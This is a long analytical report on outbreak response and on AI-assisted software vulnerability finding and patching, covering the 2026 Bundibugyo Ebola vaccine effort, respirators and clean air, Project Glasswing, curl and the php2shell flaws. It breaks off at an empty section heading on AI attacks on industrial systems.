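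The early steps went quickly. The Serum Institute of India took two weeks to make the first doses of a vaccine designed at Oxford University. It had stockpiled about 620,000 doses by mid-July, before anyone had tested the vaccine in people, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026). Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* reports that the first volunteers received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. That interval was more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

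By day 100, two vaccines had reached phase 1 trials and neither was approved. A trial to test whether the Oxford vaccine prevents disease began on 30 November, day 197. By then the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026). AllAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* reports that the WHO expects results in early 2027.

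The trial offers vaccination to the contacts of confirmed patients, a method called ring vaccination. Contacts are much more likely than other people to catch the disease, so researchers need fewer participants to see whether a vaccine works. But the method depends on finding those contacts, and WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that health workers were still discovering cases among people nobody had been monitoring, in a region with frequent violence.

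Much of the delay came from practical problems rather than design. Laboratories had suitable tests and blood samples from survivors, but CEPI reports that they lost time arranging transport and the agreements needed to take samples across borders. Facilities for testing vaccines on animals were also scarce at first. AI could draft a sample-sharing agreement in minutes, but governments and laboratories would still have to accept it.

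CEPI attributes the speed of the early steps to years of work on related viruses and to production methods that manufacturers can adapt to a new antigen. The same preparation should help against altered versions of known viruses, which Kaelber considers the most likely near-term threat, but it would help less against a pathogen from a neglected family. Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) cites a progress report that, even before this epidemic, had found the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas".

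### Slowing the spread until a vaccine arrives

The Bundibugyo epidemic is the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record, but an airborne disease could spread much faster. There were at least 695 infections by mid-June, according to *Scientists Race to Test Treatments as Ebola Outbreak Widens* (Zimmer and Nolen, 2026). The total reached 12,100 by the end of November, so it doubled roughly every six weeks.

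If infections instead doubled every four days and nothing slowed the spread, one case would become about 34 million in 100 days (25 doublings). The real position could be worse, because the 100 days begin when somebody recognises the threat, and by then thousands of people may have the disease. Coller adds that the target was designed around natural outbreaks, which start among animals in one place, and an attack might not follow that pattern.

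Other measures therefore have to slow the disease until a vaccine is ready. Their effect depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and eventually dies out if R stays below 1. R depends on how people live as well as on the pathogen. Barnsley and colleagues estimated it separately for each country because population mixing and government restrictions varied.

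Suppose R is 3. A measure that halves transmission brings it down to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. A second, independent measure that halves the remaining transmission brings it down to 0.75. A thousand infections would then lead to about 750 more, then 560, then 420, for a total of about 3,000 further infections before the outbreak ended.

Even the first measure would slow the outbreak considerably. With R at 3 and a doubling time of four days, each round of infections takes about 6.3 days. After 100 days, the round of infections descended from a single case would number about 34 million with R at 3, but only about 600 with R at 1.5. The vaccine would take as long to develop, but it would arrive while the outbreak was small enough to contain.

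The second measure halves R again only if the two measures are independent. Suppose half of all transmission happens in public buildings and half at home, and a city installs air filters and ultraviolet lamps only in public buildings. If each measure halves transmission there, together they cut it by three-quarters, but transmission at home is unchanged. R falls from 3 to about 1.9, rather than to 0.75. At that point, masks for people caring for the sick at home would reduce transmission more than a third device in public buildings.

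Testing can also reduce R by showing who should isolate, and tests usually arrive sooner than vaccines. IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026) shows that the WHO had listed three diagnostic tests for emergency use by day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency.

### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so air passes through the filter rather than round the edges. The N95, a common American type, must stop at least 95% of test particles in the laboratory. Trials comparing respirators with ordinary surgical masks among health workers have given less clear results, partly because the workers take them off to eat, rest and talk.

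This matters more than the quality of the filter. If respirators block a share e of transmission when people wear them, and people wear them where a share w of transmission would happen, then:

new R = R × (1 − w × e)

If R is 3, a respirator that blocks 90% of transmission lowers R to 1.38 when people wear it in the settings where 60% of transmission happens. A better filter that blocks 99% would lower R only to 1.22. If people wore the original respirator in settings that account for 80% of transmission, R would fall to 0.84 and the outbreak would shrink. These figures are invented, but they suggest that designers should concentrate on comfort and fit.

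The safety questions are mostly practical. A poorly sealed mask gives its wearer false confidence, and some people with heart or lung disease find it hard to breathe through a tight one. Disposable respirators also deteriorate in storage. Reusable rubber ones cost more each, but a stockpile needs far fewer. A million essential workers using one disposable respirator a day would need 100 million for 100 days, but could instead use a million reusable masks and some spare filters.

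### Clean air and ultraviolet light

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and filtration removes particles from indoor air, so both lower the concentration of an airborne pathogen. If an infected person steadily releases the pathogen into well-mixed air, its concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to how many times an hour the room's air is replaced or cleaned. Going from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration by two-thirds, but going from six to ten cuts what remains by only 40%.

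Engineers understand these calculations well, but the calculations describe the shared air of a room and don't cover two people talking face to face, where one breathes in the other's breath before it mixes. Filters pose few direct dangers, though people may switch off noisy ones. Ventilation can increase heating bills and bring in polluted air.

Ultraviolet light disables microbes in the air by damaging their genetic material. Ordinary germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers place them above head height or inside a closed device. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) describes tests of one upper-room device in a chamber at the University of Leeds. With ventilation already changing the air six times an hour, the device reduced two kinds of airborne bacteria and a stand-in virus by 97% to 99.7%. The 99.7% reduction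 is equivalent to almost 2,000 extra air changes an hour.

These numbers are impressive, but they come from an organisation promoting the device, and they measure microbes in a chamber rather than illness in a hospital. CHAIR planned to begin hospital trials in November, subject to funding. Hospitals are a sensible place to test whether clean air prevents infections, since Canadian figures quoted by CHAIR suggest that up to 40% of hospital patients with Covid-19 or flu caught it there.

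Far-ultraviolet light, usually at about 222 nanometres, might be safe to shine directly into occupied rooms, because the outermost layers of the skin and eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells that it could damage. It might even clean the air between two people who are talking. Far-ultraviolet lamps kill microbes well in laboratory tests, but there is much less evidence that they reduce infections in ordinary buildings. Researchers also know little about the effects of many years of exposure, especially on the eyes. The lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with indoor chemicals to form other pollutants, so they are a poor substitute for ventilation.

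### What AI can add to physical protection

AI cannot do most of the work of physical protection, which is making respirators, filters and lamps in factories and installing equipment in buildings. It might help design a more comfortable mask or a cheaper lamp, but somebody would still have to manufacture millions of them.

AI may be more useful for deciding where to start. Suppose a city has 10,000 public buildings and its workers can equip 20 a week, so equipping them all would take almost ten years. If AI could use floor plans, visitor numbers and air measurements to identify the 1,000 buildings where most transmission would happen, workers could equip those in less than a year. Even imperfect estimates could improve on choosing buildings at random. AI could also help analyse trials of clean air, but researchers would still have to wait for people to fall ill, as they do in vaccine trials.

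### A permanent rapid-response programme

Coller wants the American government to treat rapid countermeasures as part of national defence. In January 2026 he made the case for mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's vaccine, in *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon*. He later called for a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that bought factory capacity for Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew when one would be ready. He argues that the original programme worked but was improvised, and that the country then went back to relying on drug companies, which have no market for a medicine against a pathogen that doesn't exist.

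Coller's programme would keep factories running at all times and support several technologies. Once a year it would run a timed exercise to develop a countermeasure to a hypothetical viral genome, and publish the results. Congress would establish the programme by law so that it could survive changes of president. Coller accepts that it might go unused for decades, which makes it vulnerable to cuts in vaccine funding.

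Coller directs an RNA research centre and co-founded an industry alliance for mRNA medicines, so he has an interest in such spending. Still, the Bundibugyo epidemic supports much of what he says, since the fastest steps were those manufacturers had already prepared for. His claim that the science is no longer the hard part is less convincing. He expects that in a few years AI will design countermeasures within hours, but Moderna needed only a day and a half to design its vaccine in 2020. Finding out whether the vaccine protected people took longer than any other scientific step, both then and in 2026.

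Nobody can fully establish whether a treatment works in people before the disease exists. Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* points out that scientists cannot run human trials on a new virus of unknown lethality. Even for Bundibugyo virus, which first appeared in 2007, scientists had promising results in cells and animals but did not take them much further, because there had been only two small outbreaks and money was limited. One antibody, MBP134, had protected monkeys. An American doctor who caught the disease in 2026 received MBP134 with the antiviral remdesivir and recovered, but Zimmer and Nolen explain that nobody can tell whether either drug helped him. Finding out requires a trial that compares treated patients with others who receive only supportive care.

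Researchers can at least start such a trial quickly if they have prepared for it. The WHO's trial of the two drugs recruited its 200th patient within 14 weeks of the emergency declaration, which IPPS calls the fastest start and recruitment for any randomised trial of Ebola treatments.

American regulators can also approve a drug on the basis of animal tests when human trials would be unethical or impractical. They approved tecovirimat for smallpox this way in 2018. When researchers later tested it in patients with mpox, a related disease, skin lesions healed no faster than with a placebo. The drug might still work against smallpox, but the result is a reason not to rely on stockpiled drugs that haven't been tested in patients.

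Coller's yearly exercise could measure how fast a team can design a countermeasure, make it and test it in animals. It could also include a small trial of whether a vaccine is safe and produces antibodies, because volunteers would not need to be exposed to the virus. The exercise could not show that the vaccine prevents disease. The government could use the same exercise to time how long hospitals take to hand out respirators and switch on extra filters, since these would have to protect people until a trial showed whether the vaccine worked.

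## Can AI fix software before attackers exploit it?

Software fixes can spread much faster than vaccines. Defenders have also already used AI on software at a large scale, so there is evidence about whether AI can strengthen a target before attackers reach it. So far, AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find, but people still have to check and repair most of them and can't keep up.

### From a flaw to a fix

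Defenders usually deal with a vulnerability in six steps:

1. Somebody finds it, by reading the code or by feeding the program strange inputs until something goes wrong.
2. Somebody confirms it, by reproducing the problem and judging how much harm an attacker could do with it. This is triage.
3. The finder reports it privately to the program's maintainers, and by convention gives them up to 90 days before making the details public.
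4. The maintainers write a patch.
5. They test that the patch closes the hole and that the rest of the program still works.
6. They publish the patch, usually with a notice telling users to update.

AI is now very good at finding software flaws, the first step in fixing them. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, models found under 20% of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic figures in *Anthropic lancia OSS Scanner, scansioni di sicurezza gratuite con l'IA* (2026).

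AI's record on the other steps is mixed. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and servers almost everywhere. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he writes that demonstrating a flaw used to be a complicated part of reporting it, but now takes only a prompt or two. He finds AI models much worse at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though he says people struggle with this too. Some of the models' patches are almost exactly right, but most need human work.

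### A contest with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so it is hard to say what share of them an AI has found. For its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, the US military's research agency DARPA avoided this problem by planting flaws in copies of real programs. The contest tested whether automated systems could find and patch the planted flaws without human help.

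Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for AI models, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. The programs they had to fix were open-source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code, and the organisers favoured those that hospitals and other critical services depend on. The organisers made most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the AI models could not have memorised the answers.

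Teams earned up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving that a flaw existed. The organisers tested each patch against the attack inputs that any team had found, and the patched program still had to work. Teams lost points for inaccurate submissions because these would waste a real maintainer's time.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them. These are combined totals, so any one system may have done considerably worse.

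DARPA's average cost of about $152 was per task, not per flaw fixed. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by the second-placed team, Trail of Bits, shows that a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's report or a bundle linking several of these. Several teams could also, in effect, be paid for the same discovery. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That is still cheap for a serious flaw, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for one.

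The results partly carried over to real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They had to adapt their systems first, partly because maintainers needed readable reports rather than the raw data that the contest's scoring software could process.

### Project Glasswing

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic withheld the model from the public. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Google,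 Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. The partners mostly searched their own software, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 400 of these flaws in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which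 could have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Anthropic said in the same update that defenders were now limited by how fast people could check, report and patch flaws, and no longer by how fast they could find them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97 of them.

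Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 in three weeks with Claude Security, a commercial tool that uses a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic says this is because a company can change its own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who first have to assess a stranger's report. This suggests that most of these flaws are not especially hard to fix, but that too few people have the time and authority to fix them.

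### How many flaws has Glasswing fixed?

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its open-source findings. On 2 November it showed the following totals:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
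| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A week later, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck called the results a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes. He also calculates that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15.

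The two counts of fixes come from different parts of Anthropic's records. The 629 are flaws for which maintainers have released a patch since receiving the report, whether or not they replied to it. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in the public ledger, where Anthropic registers each finding in coded form. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sets of figures and treats the 217 as part of the 629. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch, and this delay probably explains much of the gap.

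Garrity's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. He found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and flaws usually enter that catalogue around the time they are fixed.

Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, who can't patch flaws that nobody has told them about. They had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12%, which is twice the share in May. But between 22 May and 2 November they patched only about three a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. Some of those flaws may not deserve a patch, so the true backlog may be smaller, but it was growing.

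Anthropic calls human triage the "rate limiting step", but its table suggests a second backlog of confirmed findings waiting to be reported. The outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings, and Anthropic had reported fewer than 2,000 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity.

The 6,009 confirmed findings are 94.2% of those checked, which is the success rate Anthropic reports. Only 17% of all findings have been checked, and the firms check the ones that look most serious first, so the rest may be less reliable. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate also counts as successes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. It therefore measures how often the AI is right that a flaw exists, not how often the report is useful. In May, the firms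 had confirmed 90.6% of the apparently serious findings as real, but only 62.4% as serious.

The ledger lists about 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic defines as findings that match another of its own. Garrity doubts the 94.2% figure because he thinks the duplicates built up as other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. By Anthropic's definition, though, the duplicates did not come from other people's findings. They are still a problem, because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers, and three of its totals fell between October and November after it stopped counting them.

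He also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. He may be right, but the number could also be low because patches reached users in time.

Neither count includes what the partners fix in their own products. Cornelißen points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws quietly, without adding them to Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox exceed VulnCheck's total for the whole open-source effort. Glasswing has therefore almost certainly fixed more than 629 flaws, but outsiders can't check how many more, or confirm the 10,000 serious flaws announced in May.

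Both sides have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its article ends with an advertisement for its products, as Cornelißen notes. Anthropic sells the models and a scanning tool. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project, which reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He attributes this rate to checking every finding before a maintainer sees it, which also keeps the number of findings low.

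### The view from curl

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos report on curl that Stenberg received in May 2026. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after hours of checking, his team found that only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg had used several other AI tools on curl before Glasswing, and they had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year. He saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than those tools had, so he concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing. But he also thinks AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than anything before them, and that a project that doesn't use them is leaving flaws for attackers to find.

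The next few months supported both opinions. A later release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The security company Aisle has used its own AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else, so Anthropic's model was evidently not essential for this work.

The reports also exhausted the maintainers. In July they refused to accept any for a month. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), the archive of his blog, records their relief at having time to improve the program again. Stenberg says the problem was now a flood of accurate reports, and that those invented by AI had practically disappeared since the spring.

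On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported the worst flaw in curl for years. She had found it with OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic had not yet launched. When curl uploaded a file, a malicious server could make it use memory it had already released, and then run the attacker's code. Stenberg thinks a crash was much more likely than a successful attack, because an attack needed so many conditions to be right. Still, it was only the third flaw since 2021 that his team had rated high in severity. They confirmed it within hours, shortened their release schedule by two weeks and published the patch on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 lesser flaws.

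In early November the same service sent curl 45 more reports. Maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability described in the report. VulnCheck's article cites an earlier count, made when the team had assessed only some of the reports. Stenberg notes that curl has recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which lowers the success rate. He also wrote that his team might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

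One tool therefore produced curl's most important report of the year and dozens of unimportant ones. If the maintainers had stopped reading in August, they would have missed the serious flaw. They needed hours of skilled work to find out which report mattered.

### Easing the bottleneck

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October. It regularly scans participating open-source projects for free and sends the AI's reports straight to the maintainers, with no human check by Anthropic. This removes Anthropic's triage queue, but the maintainers must do the triage instead. The service is meant for teams that can already keep up with the serious reports they get, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). The unchecked reports carry no 90-day deadline.

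Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical, from 48 projects. They judged that 85 were good enough to report, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, says that Anthropic's reports are as good as people's and sometimes better. These results are much better than curl's, but the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low, and few programs have been searched as often as curl. The most serious findings in less thoroughly examined programs may be worth reading before anyone has checked them, while a long list of minor ones may not.

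AI could also do more of the triage. It already produces demonstrations that a maintainer can run to check whether a flaw exists. Severity is harder to judge because it depends on how people use the program. In a VulnCheck comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Stenberg sees many reports that rely on combinations of settings no real user would choose.

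Claude Security drafts a patch for each flaw it confirms, and a person must approve the patch before anything changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*. Human review is still useful because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. It might block the input that demonstrated the flaw but not a slightly different one, or break something that nobody thought to test. DARPA's contest required each patch to survive the attack inputs found by every team, which addresses the first problem better than the second. An AI could run such checks on thousands of patches, leaving people to review only the change itself.

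Many companies use old versions of software for years because upgrading can break other programs. Lightwell, a programme from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, adapts each fix to the old version a customer already runs, which is called backporting. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* reports that IBM and Red Hat say they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular libraries for the Java programming language. They have not named the libraries or said how serious the flaws were, so outsiders can't judge the claim. Customers also get the patches before they are released publicly.

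### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders could also write software in which certain flaws can't occur. Much of the world's basic software, including curl, is written in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory or use memory it has already released. Attackers have long used such errors to take control of computers. Newer languages such as Rust reject most programs that could make these errors. Roughly two-thirds of the catalogued flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. The true proportion may be lower, because memory errors often crash a program, which makes them easy for an AI to confirm.

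AI has made it cheap to rewrite software in a safer language. This autumn somebody used AI agents to convert curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks, for a stated cost of $8,600. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, is unimpressed, because the copy lacks about 200 bug fixes that his team made in those three weeks and somebody would have to keep maintaining it. He also calculated that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities his team had confirmed in 2026, or 17%. That is a low estimate for software in general, since curl's developers have spent decades guarding against memory errors. But one of the 14 was the flaw that let a server run its own code on the machine using curl, so the errors that Rust prevents may account for more than 17% of the danger.

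Formal verification can rule out more flaws than Rust can. Engineers write a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what a program must always or never do, and then prove that the code meets it. The proof covers every possible input, while testing can only try some of them. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion a second would need almost 600 years to test them all. Formal verification could also have caught the wolfSSL flaw, a mistake in checking certificates that Rust would probably have allowed.

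The drawback of verification has been the labour it takes. The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of the computer). Researchers finished its first proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, verifying curl would take around 400 person-years, and its developers make about ten changes a day, any of which might require a new proof. AI would have to do nearly all of this work to make verification practical for a project like curl.

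AI is unusually well suited to writing proofs that software meets its specification, because a simple program can check every step, so defenders would not need to trust the AI. They would still need to trust the specification, since the proof doesn't cover dangers that the specification leaves out. For the next few years, verification seems most realistic for small, critical components, such as encryption and the code that keeps one program from interfering with another.

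### What a patch tells attackers

Most software will stay unverified and need patches, but publishing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. With open-source software, anyone can compare the code before and after the change and see which lines were wrong. With closed-source software, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the compiled program, which is harder, but AI can help. They can then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

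Similarly, whenever curl announces fixes, Stenberg sees researchers immediately give them to AI models to look for related mistakes or gaps in the repair. Those researchers report what they find, but an attacker could use the same method and keep quiet.

Maintainers can reduce this risk by keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready. Stenberg's team did this with the serious flaw in September, warning only Linux distributors and paying customers in advance. But secrecy takes effort, and since 26 October curl has handled all low- and medium-severity reports in public because its maintainers were overloaded and hoped outsiders would help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws.

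Releasing patches faster can make things worse for users who are slow to update. The average number of publicly known flaws on a computer is the rate at which patches come out multiplied by the average time its owner takes to install them. If ten relevant patches come out each month and the owner takes two months to install them, about 20 known flaws are unpatched at any time. If AI raises the rate to 100 a month and the owner still takes two months, that number rises to 200. The flaws existed before the patches came out, but attackers would have had to find them themselves.

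Some owners don't know which software they have. Staff at a large American power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library that a security scan had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because another application had installed it. Replacing the library without knowing how that application's makers had built it would very probably have crashed the application.

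## Can AI protect power, water and hospitals?

An owner who knows exactly which software a machine runs still has to install any patches. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

### Why industrial computers stay unpatched

Power stations, waterworks and hospitals depend on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and scanners. Owners may keep this equipment for 20 or 30 years, but the manufacturer may stop supporting the software or go out of business long before then.

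Installing an update usually means restarting the computer, and a waterworks can't stop pumping every time a patch comes out, so many operators wait for planned maintenance. If a plant shuts down once a year, its operators wait six months on average to install a new patch. If AI cut the time needed to write a patch from two weeks to one day, the total time from reporting a flaw to fixing it would fall only from about 28 weeks to about 26.

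Operators also have reason to fear patching. In November 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage at the National Security Agency, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026). A failed update at a waterworks could cut off a town's water. On a medical device it could injure a patient, so the manufacturer has to test each change and a regulator may have to approve it. Small operators may have no security staff.

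### How AI helped find the PHP flaws

The best recent measurements of how quickly people install an urgent patch come from PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together known as php2shell. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warns that either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. One flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while preparing data, because it may then treat the half-finished data as complete when it cleans up.

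Press accounts differ on who found the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) credits researchers at the security company Calif, and quotes a consultant who says the researchers used an AI model but a human decided where to look. The PHP Foundation's account could explain the difference. The foundation, which funds the language's development, says that a Calif researcher and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on 11 August, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

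A developer had noticed signs of the problem in 2024. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) explains that nobody had yet shown how to exploit it, and that some fixes would have broken existing programs. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled. After the reports in August, the team took 71 days to release one. AI tools checked reports and grouped those with the same cause, but people made every decision and worked on every patch. According to Tom's Hardware, the Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

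The two reports came on the same day, which is weak evidence that AI-assisted searchers find the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders who patch in time. Here they may have been slightly late, because Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned about the flaws.

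The release also went badly. The developers had planned it for 22 October but brought it forward after details leaked. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and the security company Chainguard released repaired software before the official announcement. The Foundation says this let attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

### Who installed the patch

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised anyone who couldn't patch to take their systems offline. ITPro reports that London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia did so. The Australian Signals Directorate took down cyber.gov.au, which carried its advice about the flaws.

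IPinfo, a company that collects data about internet addresses, checked the PHP version on tens of thousands of live websites every day for two weeks. On five networks whose hosting companies update PHP for their customers, 95.6% of sites showed a fixed version within two days. On four cloud services where each owner installs the updates, the figure was 12.5%. The results after two weeks were:

| Websites | Share showing a fixed version |
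|---|---|
| Five networks where the host installs updates | 96.4% |
| Four cloud services where the owner installs updates | 22.7% |
| All other networks in the study | 39.3% |
| Sites that began on older versions (PHP 5.4 to 8.1) | 2.8% |

These figures are minimums, because some suppliers fix PHP without changing its version number. IPinfo chose the five managed networks, so those networks may be better than average. But each of the four cloud services ended between 21% and 24%, which suggests that the low rate was not specific to one company's customers.

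Over half of the cloud updates that IPinfo could see happened in the first two days, so most owners who did not update quickly did not update at all. Two-thirds of the cloud sites that stayed unpatched had already been at least four releases behind.

Many owners had no ready-made update to install. PHP's developers no longer support version 8.1 or older, though they made an exception and published source-code fixes for three old versions. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that about a week after the patch, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 32.4 million PHP services still running a version it considered vulnerable. Only about 8.8 million of them could simply switch to a finished release. The rest needed a special fix or a larger upgrade, which might mean rewriting parts of the website.

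By 19 November more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). PHP's developers were about to release another set of critical fixes that day.

### Whether attacks followed

Attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers within hours of the release, and attempts soon reached the millions. On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that attackers were using the flaws.

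Confirmed break-ins were rare. The security company Dream says that Chinese attackers took control of 25 machines, mainly Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and that some belonged to organisations linked to the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) quotes Dream's finding that the attackers got in through a management page that nobody should have exposed to the internet. They combined the php2shell exploit with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Palo Alto's researchers reported a separate breach of a European government, then withdrew the claim that php2shell was responsible.

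Some experts now think the alarm was overblown. An attack depends on each PHP installation's build and configuration, so attackers couldn't write one program that worked everywhere. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) cites the security company Kaspersky, which says attackers found about 19,000 devices and selected only 240 as targets.

The difficulty of the attack therefore seems to have protected more servers than the patch did. If a single program had worked against every copy of PHP, slow patching would have left attackers with tens of millions of easy targets. Some break-ins may still be undiscovered.

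IPinfo's study covers websites, not industrial equipment, but many devices also contain PHP. Siemens, Schneider Electric, ABB and other industrial suppliers have confirmed that the flaws affected some of their products (Kovacs, 2026, *Industrial Vendors Check Products for PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). PHP also runs the control pages of cameras, routers and building controls. Owners of these devices can't replace PHP themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer to do it (Knake, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Patching these devices is probably slower than patching websites, though nobody seems to have measured it.

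### How well AI can attack industrial systems

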